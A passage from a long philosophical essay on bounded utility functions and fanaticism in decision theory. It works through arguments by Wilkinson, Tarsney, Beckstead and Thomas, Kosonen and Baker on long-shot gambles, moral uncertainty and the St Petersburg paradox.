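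The restriction also removes one objection to bounded agents. In the galaxy example, C succeeds exactly when the distant lives exist, so Wilkinson's principle doesn't apply to that choice. But the principle still supports fanaticism through Tarsney's theorem. Given a suitable independent background, the risky option plus the background stochastically dominates the safe option plus the same background. The principle then implies that the risky option is better even without the background.

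Wilkinson's most modest reason for accepting the restricted principle but not the general one is that intuitions about Egypt deserve as much respect as stochastic dominance and transitivity allow. He also considers a defence based on risk: adding a lottery to itself doubles a bet, whereas adding it to its mirror image hedges the bet, and it seems reasonable for this difference to matter. He rejects this defence because the restricted principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies almost every verdict of expected value theory, so anyone who accepts it must give up nearly all sensitivity to risk.

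His preferred defence uses a principle about learning. Suppose every possible discovery about the Indus Valley would leave you with the same two options, except that all their outcomes would be better or worse by some fixed amount. If one option would be better after every discovery, it should be better now. This principle is weaker than the reflection principle that rules out fanaticism, because it applies only when every discovery would leave you with essentially the same choice.

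A bounded expected utility maximizer can accept this principle about learning. To reach the restricted form of separability, Wilkinson also needs to assume that the fixed amount never changes which option is better, which is background independence again. He supports this assumption by suggesting that betterness is fundamentally about differences in value, not absolute amounts. Someone who thinks that additional lives matter less when the universe already contains many will reject that claim and find the argument unpersuasive.

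The objection is still serious, since most people share the intuition about Egypt. But it also applies to many views without a utility ceiling. An agent with logarithmic utility also refuses the 60% chance of saving two million people when there are no other lives to count, and accepts it when there are enough. Unaffected lives can influence the choices of almost any agent who doesn't maximize expected value, even one with unbounded utility.

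### Counting only the difference one makes

Perhaps a bounded agent should leave ancient Egypt and distant galaxies out of its calculations and apply the ceiling only to the difference it makes. In the galaxy example, the agent would compare each option with creating nobody. It would then be choosing between a 50% chance of adding 10 trillion lives and a 0.05% chance of adding 10 billion, and it would sensibly choose C. Beckstead and Thomas mention this idea and cite objections by Greaves and colleagues (2022), which they think apply to all timid views.

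The repair works badly if the agent measures differences from whatever it currently holds. Suppose three rescue plans save different numbers of people in three equally likely cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Plan B | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Plan C | 300 | 100 | 200 |

The agent values a gain of d lives at d/(d + 100) and a loss of d lives at minus the same amount, so its utility has both a ceiling and a floor. If it holds plan A and considers plan B, it sees a gain of 100 lives in two of the cases and a loss of 200 in the third. The gains are worth 0.5 each and the loss is worth about −0.67, so it switches. The moves from B to C and from C back to A have the same pattern of gains and losses, so it makes those too. It would make all three switches even if each one meant saving one fewer person in every case, and it would then hold plan A again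 with three fewer people saved.

If the agent measures every difference from plan A, its preferences no longer form a circle, because it ranks B above A and A above C. But it would still switch from A, which gives equal chances of saving 100, 200 or 300 people, to B, which gives equal chances of saving 99, 199 or 299. This violates stochastic dominance.

The circle depends on the floor as well as the ceiling. If each further life lost counted at least as much as the last, and each further life gained counted no more than the last, the agent would switch only when this raised the expected number of lives saved. It therefore could not return to where it began. But it would be fanatical about losses, and might refuse to save a million people because of a tiny chance of doing immense harm.

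Moving the zero point also makes preferences inconsistent over time. A person at the start of life might expect to face, at age 400, the earlier choice between 100 more years for certain and a 60% chance of 200 more. If they count years from birth, they want their older self to take the gamble. But if the older self counts only the years still to come, it prefers the certain 100. The younger self would therefore pay to commit to a gamble that the older self would pay to get out of.

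Another way to exclude ancient Egypt is to count only the value of events that one could in principle influence. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that the problem doesn't depend on distance. It is also strange for a choice to depend so heavily on unaffected people who live nearby.

### Better for no one and worse for some

One option seems better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. When the options are prospects, philosophers call this principle ex ante Pareto. Kosonen (2022) shows in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that bounded total utilitarianism violates it.

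In a numerical example, Alice chooses between a safe and a risky prospect, and her choice affects nobody else. Nine other people will have good lives in one case and neutral lives, neither good nor bad, in the other. The numbers stand for lifetime well-being.

| | Case 1 (50%) | Case 2 (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, if she plays safe | 100 | 100 |
| Alice, if she takes the risk | 300 | 50 |
| Each of the nine others, either way | 100 | 0 |

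Let Alice's own utility be w/(w + 100), where w is her well-being. Playing safe gives her a utility of 0.5, and taking the risk gives her an expected utility of about 0.54. Taking the risk is better for her, even though this function makes her risk-averse, and her choice does not affect the others.

If we apply the same function to everyone's total well-being, playing safe gives totals of 1,000 in the first case and 100 in the second, with an expected utility of about 0.70. Taking the risk gives totals of 1,200 and 50, with an expected utility of about 0.63. The bounded theory therefore recommends playing safe, which is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else. Her possible gain counts for little because it comes when the others are already doing well, while her possible loss counts for more because it comes when nobody is doing well.

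The problem would remain even if Alice had a different attitude to risk. Kosonen proves that it arises whenever the utility of total well-being has both a ceiling and a floor. One example is a gamble with an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's well-being by some fixed amount.

1. If the theory approved of this gamble however well off everyone else was, each equal increase in total well-being would have to add at least as much utility as the one before. Utility would then have no ceiling.
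2. If the theory disapproved of the gamble however badly off everyone else was, each equal decrease would have to subtract at least as much utility as the one before. Utility would then have no floor.
3. With both bounds, the theory must therefore favour the gamble against some backgrounds and oppose it against others. Whether the gamble is good for Alice does not depend on those backgrounds, so the theory and Alice's interests must sometimes conflict.

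The conflict also follows from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's good and the overall good both conform to expected utility theory, and the overall good respects ex ante Pareto, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone has the same weight and there could be any number of people, the sum has no ceiling. Utilitarians often cite this theorem as one of the best arguments for their view, but those who adopt a ceiling to avoid fanaticism have to give up one of its premises.

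The defender of bounded utility can reply that other respectable theories also reject ex ante Pareto. Some versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, forbid gambles that are good for the only person they affect. Kosonen shows that ignoring small probabilities also conflicts with ex ante Pareto, and cites work by Goodsell in which many theories face similar problems if individual well-being is unbounded. Averaging well-being instead of adding it up gives a bounded result whenever each person's utility is bounded. But the average view can prefer adding a few miserable people to adding many whose lives are good but below average, and it was the original target of the Egyptology objection.

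A person could also cap the value of each life and add up the values. This respects ex ante Pareto and lets the person refuse Omega's offers of a longer life. But the total grows without limit as the number of people grows, so the person would accept every trade if Omega offered more lives instead of more years.

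## Long shots that bounded agents still take

A utility ceiling doesn't reliably stop an agent from chasing long shots, which makes its costs harder to accept. It does stop an agent from giving up some certain goods for a tiny chance of something greater, but few real choices have that form. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2024), Tarsney argues that the intuition against fanaticism covers a much wider range of choices, and that bounded agents violate it in some of them.

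### Small shifts in probability

Suppose a person is choosing between voting and watching television for an hour. Their candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without their vote, and voting would raise that chance very slightly. Watching television would make their evening a little better whoever wins. Both election results are quite likely, and only the vote's effect on their probabilities is tiny.

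Tarsney compares choices of this kind with ordinary long shots. Suppose an agent can either gain 1 unit of value for certain or take a two-in-a-million chance of gaining a million. Suppose instead the agent already has a 49.9999% chance of gaining a million, and can either add 1 to every outcome or raise that chance to 50.0001%. In both choices, the sure gain adds 1 to the expected value and the alternative adds 2. Tarsney expects that anyone who finds it fanatical to reject the sure gain in the first choice will find it fanatical in the second too.

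One could still describe a vote as a tiny chance of making an enormous difference, and so as an ordinary long shot. Tarsney replies that people should ultimately care about how things turn out, not how much difference they make.

He therefore formulates a general version of anti-fanaticism. He calls a change an improvement if it makes any outcome better, such as an extra happy year for one person. According to general anti-fanaticism, there is some improvement and some small probability such that an agent should prefer making the improvement for certain to shifting that much probability, or less, from one outcome to a better one. This must hold whatever the two outcomes are and however likely each was initially.

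### A circle of sure improvements

General anti-fanaticism turns out to conflict with three principles that are very hard to reject:

- *No best outcome.* Every outcome could be better.
- *Minimal dominance.* If one outcome is better than another, an agent should prefer getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
- *Acyclicity.* Strict preferences should never form a circle. This is weaker than transitivity.

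Tarsney's proof uses n equally likely states, with n large enough that 1/n is at most the small probability in question. The table shows the case of four states. Each entry is the number of times an outcome has received the improvement, so level 5 is one improvement better than level 4.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
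| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

1. Start from a prospect with levels 0, 5, 5 and 5. Improving every outcome turns it into B. Shifting a quarter of the probability from level 0 to level 5 turns it into A. An anti-fanatic who applies the rule to shifts of a quarter prefers the sure improvement, and so prefers B to A.
2. The same reasoning applies to each later pair. For example, improving every outcome of the prospect 1, 1, 6, 6 gives C, and shifting a quarter of the probability from level 1 to level 6 gives B. The anti-fanatic therefore prefers C to B, D to C and E to D.
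3. But A gives level 5 for certain and E gives level 4 for certain. Since outcomes can always get better, level 5 is better than level 4, and minimal dominance requires the agent to prefer A to E.
4. These preferences form a circle, which acyclicity forbids.

If the anti-fanatic applies the rule only to shifts of one in a million or less, the table needs a million states and a million and one prospects, but the proof is the same. A mirror-image proof for losses assumes that there is no worst outcome.

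Tarsney notes that Derek Parfit made a similarly structured argument against the view that a large benefit to one person outweighs tiny benefits to any number of others. Suppose someone makes a million choices affecting the same million people, each between giving one person an extra year of life and giving everyone an extra minute. Always picking the year, for a different person each time, gives everyone one extra year, while always picking the minute would give everyone almost two.

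The anti-fanatic could reject acyclicity, and Tarsney doesn't entirely dismiss this option. An agent who ignores only probability differences below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any preference cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, which would make a money pump difficult to arrange. But Tarsney considers giving up acyclicity a very serious drawback, and an agent who maximizes expected utility cannot give it up, because a ranking by expected utility never contains a cycle.

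### Where a bounded agent gives in

A bounded agent must therefore reject one of the steps in the table. Suppose level k has utility k/(k + 1). Prospect A then has expected utility 0.83 and prospect B has 0.77, so the agent rejects the first step. It would accept all the others, which gradually raise expected utility from 0.77 to 0.80. With a million states, it still rejects the first step. It would rather remove a one-in-a-million chance of ending at level 1 than improve the outcome in each of the other 999,999 states.

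An improvement adds very little utility to an outcome already near the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the two possible outcomes are a mediocre one with a utility of 0.5 and an excellent one with a utility just below 1. The agent can either make a sure improvement, which adds 0.001 to the utility of the mediocre outcome and almost nothing to that of the excellent one, or shift a 1-in-10,000 probability from the mediocre outcome to the excellent one.

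The shift adds 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 to expected utility. The improvement adds 0.001 times the probability of the mediocre outcome. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the improvement adds 0.0005 and the agent chooses it. Once the excellent outcome is more than 95% likely, the improvement adds less than 0.00005 and the agent chooses the shift. In general, this agent prefers any shift that removes more than 1/500 of the remaining risk of the mediocre outcome, so it will choose even an arbitrarily small shift if the excellent outcome is already likely enough.

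Tarsney applies the point to a choice between saving a life and slightly reducing the risk of early human extinction. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0.5 on this scale, the future will otherwise be almost as good as possible, and saving one life adds a trillionth to utility if extinction follows. If the risk of extinction is 1%, the agent will let the person die to reduce that risk by more than one in 50 trillion. Someone who adopted a ceiling to avoid giving up definite benefits for minuscule reductions in risk would still give one up in this case.

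The same reasoning explains why a bounded agent eventually refuses Omega's offers. Critics call this refusal timidity when the tiny probability protects something the agent already expects to have. But it also looks like fanaticism, because the agent gives up a large and nearly certain benefit for a tiny change in the odds.

Taking these long shots may not amount to fanaticism. Aumann objected to giving up a good life for an almost certain death, and a bounded agent still won't do that if the life is close enough to the ceiling. Tarsney agrees that bounded utility is not intuitively fanatical. He shows that if preferences are complete and transitive, minimal dominance and the absence of a best outcome imply a weak form of fanaticism. For every improvement and every small probability, there must be some pair of outcomes and some starting odds for which the agent prefers a probability shift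 of that size or less to the improvement. Bounded agents satisfy this condition without being fanatical in the original sense. The theorem shows that a ceiling cannot satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in every case, but it doesn't show that bounded agents are as fanatical as unbounded ones.

### Utility that goes flat

A flat-topped utility function might do better. Tarsney's example gives maximum utility to every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives, and minimum utility to every outcome at least as bad as a trillion people living long, miserable ones. An agent with this function comes close to satisfying general anti-fanaticism. A certain improvement that is large enough to raise every outcome to maximum utility gives the highest possible expected utility. A shift in probability can at most tie with it, by making an outcome of maximum utility certain.

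Flat utility functions violate minimal dominance, since the agent would be indifferent to adding a second trillion happy people, even if it could do so with certainty and without giving anything up. Tarsney rejects the reply that the second trillion doesn't make the world better, because he thinks whether saving or improving a life makes the world better shouldn't depend on what is convenient for decision theory. He finds flat functions implausible, but allows that someone who already accepts that great improvements add almost no utility might go one step further and say that they add none.

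The gain is also smaller than it first appears. General anti-fanaticism requires only that *some* improvement always beats a small shift in probability. With the flat function, making every outcome as good as a trillion happy lives is such an improvement, but an hour of television or the rescue of one person is far too small. In the example with utilities of 0.5 and nearly 1, replacing "nearly 1" with exactly 1 makes no important difference. The modest improvement now adds no utility to the excellent outcome, and the agent still prefers a probability shift of one in 10,000 when that outcome is more than 95% likely.

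Letting the flat agent break ties in favour of the prospect with the higher expected number of happy lives doesn't help either. The agent would then prefer two trillion happy people to one trillion, as it should. But when every outcome is above the threshold, the agent would choose by the tie-breaking rule alone, and so would give up any sure improvement for a tiny chance of a big enough population.

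### A conspiracy theory about the past

The bounded agent in these examples focuses heavily on an unlikely bad outcome because utility is easiest to gain there. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which this leads to a more familiar kind of long shot. In Utopia, everyone's life is extremely good, and reasonably reliable histories report that past lives were similarly good. The historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. The Utopians can choose between a policy that will modestly benefit everyone alive if the histories are true and one that will give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

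Suppose that a total equivalent to n good lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000). If the histories are true, the total is a trillion. If the conspiracy theory is true, past horrors cancel most of the good and leave a total of only a million. Each beneficiary gains the equivalent of a tenth of a good life.

| | Benefit to 10 billion people if the histories are true | Benefit to 1,000 people if the conspiracy theory is true |
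|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit, in good lives | 1 billion | 100 |
| Gain in utility if the benefit occurs | 0.000000001 | 0.000025 |
| Probability | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Gain in expected utility | 0.000000001 | 0.0000000025 |

The agent chooses to help a thousand people in a situation it is 99.99% sure does not exist, instead of helping ten billion people who almost certainly exist. The benefit is ten million times smaller and about ten thousand times less likely. An agent that simply added up the benefits would never make this choice.

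The result depends on how bad the hidden past was. If the true total were ten billion good lives instead of a million, benefiting the thousand people would add almost no utility, and the agent would help everyone. Even if a defender again calls the choice insurance, it undermines one of the main attractions of a ceiling. People who dislike long shots presumably don't want public policy to depend on a conspiracy theory, even when the stakes are finite and modest.

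The LessWrong post *If you truly have a bounded utility function* turns the same weakness into a version of Pascal's mugging. In its example, utility has a ceiling of 100, a life of a billion years is worth 80, and a life of 10¹⁰⁰ years is worth 99. You believe you have already lived for 4^^^^4 years, far longer than any life in the first round of Omega's offers, so your utility is almost exactly 100. A stranger then tells you that you are really a billion years old and living in a simulation, and offers to extend your life to 10¹⁰⁰ years for five dollars.

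The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the story is true, paying raises your utility by 19, and if it is false, you are already so close to the ceiling that keeping the five dollars could add almost nothing. Even if you give the story only a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being true, the expected gain from paying is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, vastly more than the remaining distance to the ceiling, so you pay. The post adds that one could choose a bounded function on which 4^^^^4 years is still well short of 100. One reader replied that the mugger would then only have to wait until you got closer.

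### Very high ceilings

A defender might regard that mugging as a remote problem, since nobody alive is near the end of a life of 4^^^^4 years, and put the ceiling far above anything humanity is likely to reach. This also reduces the timidity that critics complain about, but it makes the agent more vulnerable to ordinary muggers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?* points out that Pascal's mugging works as well as ever if the bounds are wide enough.

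Suppose an agent gives the rescue of n people a utility of n/(n + 10³⁰). Saving one person for certain has a utility of about 10⁻³⁰. A one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ people has an expected utility of 5 × 10⁻²¹, which is five billion times as much. The agent therefore lets the one person die and takes the gamble, just as an unbounded agent would. When the alternative is saving one person for certain, the agent's utility ceiling rules out only gambles with less than about a one-in-10³⁰ chance of success.

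To refuse every one-in-a-trillion gamble in favor of rescuing one person for certain, an agent must value that rescue at no less than a trillionth of its utility ceiling. Replacing 10³⁰ in the formula with a number slightly below a trillion would achieve this. But the agent would then refuse to exchange the certain rescue of a trillion people for an even chance of rescuing any larger number. Lowering the ceiling makes the agent reject more long shots but also makes it more timid, and no ceiling avoids both problems.

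### Uncertainty about the ceiling

All these agents are at least sure of their utility function. A person may instead be unsure whether value has a limit. As with the value of a long life, averaging a bounded and an unbounded view on a common scale gives an unbounded result. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without assuming a common scale. They make three assumptions:

1. Each theory of value that the person gives any credence ranks prospects by the expectation of some utility function.
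2. The person's own preferences also follow expected utility theory.
3. If every one of these theories ranks prospect A at least as high as prospect B, the person does not prefer B. If at least one of the theories also ranks A higher, the person prefers A. This is a Pareto condition, with theories in place of people.

Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + ... + αₙuₙ (up to an added constant). Every weight is positive because the person must share a theory's preference whenever all the other theories are indifferent. If the person tosses a coin to choose between two prospects, the expected utility of the toss is the average of the prospects' expected utilities, both for the person and for every theory. The formula must be linear because only a linear formula is consistent with all these averages.

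If one of the theories has no upper bound, its term in the sum grows without limit, and the person is fanatical. Suppose the utility of saving n people is n/(n + 1,000,000) + n/10¹⁵, which gives the unbounded theory very little weight. Saving a million people for certain has a utility of about 0.5, so a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving N people is better once N exceeds about 5 × 10³⁴. If the weight were a billion times smaller, the person would still take the gamble for an N a billion times larger.

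Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, uses similar conditions to argue that people who are uncertain which theory of value is true should evaluate their options by expected moral value. Beckstead and Thomas qualify their own argument by noting that the Pareto condition is most plausible when the probabilities of the outcomes don't depend on which theory is true, and that in exceptional cases the theories might cancel out, because something is good without limit on one theory and bad without limit on another.

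A person who is certain that utility is bounded may still be uncertain how high the ceiling is. Suppose they consider several views, each of which counts every life as one unit of value up to some limit. They give probability 1/2 to a limit of two lives, 1/4 to a limit of four, 1/8 to a limit of eight, and so on. If they average these views, the average grows roughly as the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of lives, so it has no ceiling even though every view has one. If the probabilities are instead 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, the average never exceeds 4. The average stays bounded only if the person's confidence in high ceilings falls quickly enough.

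Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues for the same conclusion with a more intuitive comparison. Someone thinks that value is as likely to be bounded as unbounded and has three options:

- 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- A one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

The 10 billion units seem better than the 50,000, since the theories they depend on are equally likely. A fanatic thinks the tiny chance of infinite value is better than the 10 billion units, and that ranking is the relevant one because both options yield nothing unless value is unbounded. By transitivity, the person should prefer the tiny chance of infinite value to the 50,000 units. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the argument works even for someone who gives fanaticism a probability of one in 10 billion.

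In the comments, Michael O'Connor objects that value can't be counted like apples, and that even if each theory assigns numbers to outcomes, the theories may not share a scale. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument needs only the judgement that some very large benefit on the unbounded view matters more than a modest benefit on the bounded view. That is a weaker assumption than a common scale, but O'Connor could still deny that the two benefits can be compared. The options also yield benefits only if a particular theory is true, so they lie outside the cases where Beckstead and Thomas think their Pareto condition is most plausible.

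### A ceiling over every theory

Perhaps the ceiling should apply after the person has taken all the theories into account. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines this proposal as a change to a rule that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the moral reasons to choose it. Their rule is to weight the choiceworthiness each theory assigns to an option by one's credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

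In Baker's example, a person has 99.999% confidence in a moderate theory, on which one option has a choiceworthiness of 10 and another has 5. The remaining 0.001% is in a fanatical theory, on which the figures are 5 and 1,000,000. Weighted by confidence, the totals are about 10 and 15, so the fanatical theory determines the choice. If the person first converts every figure into a utility that can't exceed 100, the totals become 9.97 and 5, and the moderate theory determines the choice.

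This works, but only because it violates the Pareto condition. Suppose that, on every theory the person takes seriously, a 60% chance of saving two million people is better than saving one million for certain. If the person is close enough to the ceiling, they will still choose the certain rescue. The conversion can also hide large differences in what is at stake. Baker imagines someone with 49% credence in a theory that gives one option a choiceworthiness of 100,000 and the other 0, and 51% credence in a theory that gives them 0 and 10,000. The first option seems clearly better, but both large figures convert to utilities of almost exactly 100, so the person chooses the second.

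Baker also asks how someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously could be certain that this ceiling is appropriate. If they give some credence to the rule without a ceiling, the same problem arises when they weigh the rules against each other, because the rule without a ceiling assigns far more importance to the fanatical option. Baker doesn't claim this settles the matter, because there is no agreed theory of how to choose between rules for handling uncertainty.

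Baker doubts that anyone knows unbounded theories are false, so insisting that they are may not exclude them. For any moral theory, another gives the same verdicts for the same reasons, but on it everything matters a thousand times as much. Ordinary moral arguments can't distinguish between the two theories, since the theories agree about every case. A bounded theory has such counterparts too, each with a higher ceiling than the last.

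### Rescaling the theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also discuss a method that limits the influence of high-stakes theories. It rescales the values each theory assigns to the available options so that their variance is 1, which gives theories with equal credence equal influence. A fanatical theory can then no longer determine the decision just because the values it assigns are enormous.

Baker objects that rescaling discards real differences in importance along with the fanatical ones. Someone might divide their credence equally between Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give up a great deal to help the extremely poor, and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should devote far more effort to helping the poor than to bowling, but after rescaling, the two views have equal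 influence. With only two options, any two theories that disagree and have equal credence cancel out, even if the choice is a matter of life and death on one theory and a trivial preference on the other.

The scale also depends on which options are available. Adding a terrible third option can widen the range of one theory's values so much that, after rescaling, its difference between the original two options almost disappears. The person may then reverse their choice between those two, even though neither has changed.

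Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, keep the original scale but replace the average. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is maximally fanatical, and propose either discarding the most extreme evaluations before averaging or comparing options by their median evaluation. In their example, a firefighting robot can attend to only one of two rooms. The left room is rated −1 and the right −2 under a utilitarian theory with 99% of the credence, and −10,000 and −1,000 under a theory of strict duties with 1%. The averages are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so a robot that uses averages goes right, as the 1% theory recommends, while one that uses the medians, −1 and −2, goes left.

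Szabo and colleagues prove that the median rule isn't fanatical. But when there are only two theories, it always uses the figures from the theory with more than half the credence. So in Baker's case, where the credences are 49% and 51%, it gives the same unattractive answer as the ceiling did.

### Following a favourite theory

A simpler way to keep improbable theories from determining your choices is to follow the theory in which you have the most credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this approach, known as My Favourite Theory, in 2014. Beckstead and Thomas mention it as an escape from their argument, since it rejects both expected utility theory and the Pareto condition as ways of dealing with uncertainty about value. Someone whose favourite theory is bounded can then refuse Omega's offers without considering the other theories.

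However, the way one counts the theories matters. Bounded views differ in how high the ceiling is and how fast utility approaches it. A person might be 95% sure that utility is bounded but divide that credence among a hundred versions, none with more than 1%. If the remaining 5% belongs to a single unbounded theory, that theory is their favourite, so they must be fanatical despite being 95% sure that fanaticism is wrong.

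In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that the approach can also recommend a sequence of choices that, taken together, are worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person gives any credence. He finds the same problem with rescaling by variance.

My Favourite Theory can lead a person to follow a plan that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory they consider possible. For example, a person divides their credence equally between two theories and is about to hear an argument that will make one of them 60% likely. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it. Afterwards, the person can accept or refuse a policy that is worth 1 unit according to the newly favoured theory and −3 according to the other. My Favourite Theory recommends accepting whichever way the argument goes. But according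 to both theories, the plan of always accepting has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, whereas always refusing has a value of 0.

### Denying that the uncertainty matters

Some philosophers reject the search for a rule. Brian Weatherson argues in *Normative Externalism* (2019) that what a person should do depends on which moral theory is true, and that uncertainty about this gives them no further reason to hedge. On this view, if value is bounded, the person should act accordingly, whatever their credence in an unbounded theory.

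Baker suggests a more limited version, on which people should hedge between moral theories but not between decision theories. If the correct decision theory includes a ceiling, a person should apply that theory to their moral uncertainty even if they doubt it. This would block Baker's objection that the problem returns one level up. But it works only if the correct theory has a ceiling, which is in dispute, and it gives no guidance to someone trying to find out whether it does. Such a person could blamelessly follow an unbounded theory to near-certain death and still count as having chosen wrongly.

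Someone who regards a utility ceiling as part of their own preferences, and not as a belief about value, can answer differently, because they needn't average moral theories to learn what they want. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people can be mistaken even about what they care about most deeply, and so should give some weight to the possibility that they care about something without limit. That possibility alone doesn't make their present preferences unbounded, but it does if they want those preferences to satisfy the Pareto condition with respect to everything they might turn out to care about. A person who is content with a ceiling has a reason to reject that condition.

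## What unbounded utility costs

A person who finds the consequences of a utility ceiling unacceptable can reject it and accept every offer Omega makes. They must then believe that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of a long enough life is better than an 80% chance of 10^(10^10) years. If the only objection were that this sounds terrible, they could reasonably keep that belief.

Like the jurors who ignored false-positive rates, other people handle small probabilities badly. Wilkinson also cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and another in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Someone who treats a 1% chance as zero will surely treat a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ as zero, and may be rejecting a gamble they imagine has no chance of success. Beckstead and Thomas suggest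 another source of error. Anyone who received such an offer in real life ought to wonder whether they had misread the evidence, been tricked or begun to hallucinate. These suspicions may affect people's judgement even of an imaginary case that excludes them.

Such explanations weaken the appeal to intuition about the end of the chain, but they don't answer objections about gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Those objections rest on general principles about when one prospect is better than another.

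### A gamble better than all its prizes

In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each result adds 1 to the expected payoff. The total, 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., grows without limit.

If the prizes are coins, Bernoulli's logarithmic utility makes the gamble worth only as much as 4 coins for certain. But the logarithm keeps expected utility finite only when the prizes grow this slowly. Every unbounded utility function allows a gamble with infinite expected utility, an observation Beckstead and Thomas trace to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934. If utility has no upper bound, then for every n some outcome has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. A gamble that gives this outcome with probability 1/2ⁿ,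 for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has infinite expected utility. For the agent who measures utility by the height of the tower, such a gamble could offer a half chance of 10^^2 years of life, a quarter chance of 10^^4 years, an eighth chance of 10^^8 years, and so on. If utility has a ceiling, no gamble can have an expected utility above it.

Infinite expectations are hard to compare. Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd" gamble always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble, so it is surely better, yet both have infinite expectations. A defender of unbounded utility could blame this on crude arithmetic, but Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is fanatical faces a more serious problem, whether or not they calculate expected utilities.

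1. Take any payoff x₀. By fanaticism, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure.
2. There is likewise an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, an x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for sure, and so on.
3. Let G be the gamble that gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.
4. Compare G with a ticket that pays x₃ in the same cases as G and nothing otherwise. G always turns out at least as well as the ticket, so it is at least as good. The ticket is better than x₂ for sure, so G is too.
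5. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so G is better than each of its own possible results.

Step 4 relies on a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call outcome-outcome dominance, which says that if A would turn out at least as well as B no matter what, then A is at least as good as B. They pair it with prospect-outcome dominance, which says that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. Since G is better than every possible outcome of G, the second principle implies that G is better than itself. A fanatic who accepts transitivity must therefore reject one of the two principles. An agent with bounded utility can keep both, because every gamble has at least one possible outcome whose utility is at least as high as the gamble's expected utility.

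The second principle is easier to give up. A fanatic might say that an unplayed St Petersburg gamble is better than any prize it could yield, because no prize is as good as the open-ended chance of a larger one.

### Lin and the two tickets

Russell and Isaacs describe what can happen to someone who takes that position. Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns ticket A for a St Petersburg gamble with prizes in dollars. A stranger offers her $100 and ticket B, for a separate game with the same odds, in exchange for ticket A. The trip to the stranger's house costs $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that ticket B has won $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever ticket B had won, so the trip was certain to leave her $50 poorer than if she had stayed at home.

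Lin might try to avoid this by predicting her own choices. In a second version of the story, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her what ticket A has won, and offer her ticket B for $100. Lin knows that she will value an unplayed ticket more than any actual prize, so she would pay. She therefore pays $50 to keep the stranger away, though she would have done better to let the stranger in and keep her own ticket.

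Lin's ticket also has no fair price. If the game stopped after n tosses, the ticket would be worth n dollars, so the full game is worth more than any finite sum. But the game is certain to pay a finite sum, so any outcome worth more than every finite sum would be better than the ticket. So no outcome, even an imaginary one, could be exactly as good as the ticket, and Russell and Isaacs conclude that no utility, finite or infinite, can represent its value.

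Lin violates the countable sure-thing principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with positive probability. If A is at least as good as B given each case, and better given at least one, then A is better than B. Lin prefers ticket A given any particular result for ticket B, but she prefers ticket B given any particular result for ticket A. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

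The decision theorist Leonard Savage made the version for finite lists a central part of expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it apply equally well to infinite lists. People who violate either version may follow a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another, pay to avoid free information, or refuse advice from a better-informed friend who shares their values. Some philosophers reply that a person's choices at different times are like the choices of different people, so a bad sequence need not show irrationality, but this would also excuse violations of the finite version.

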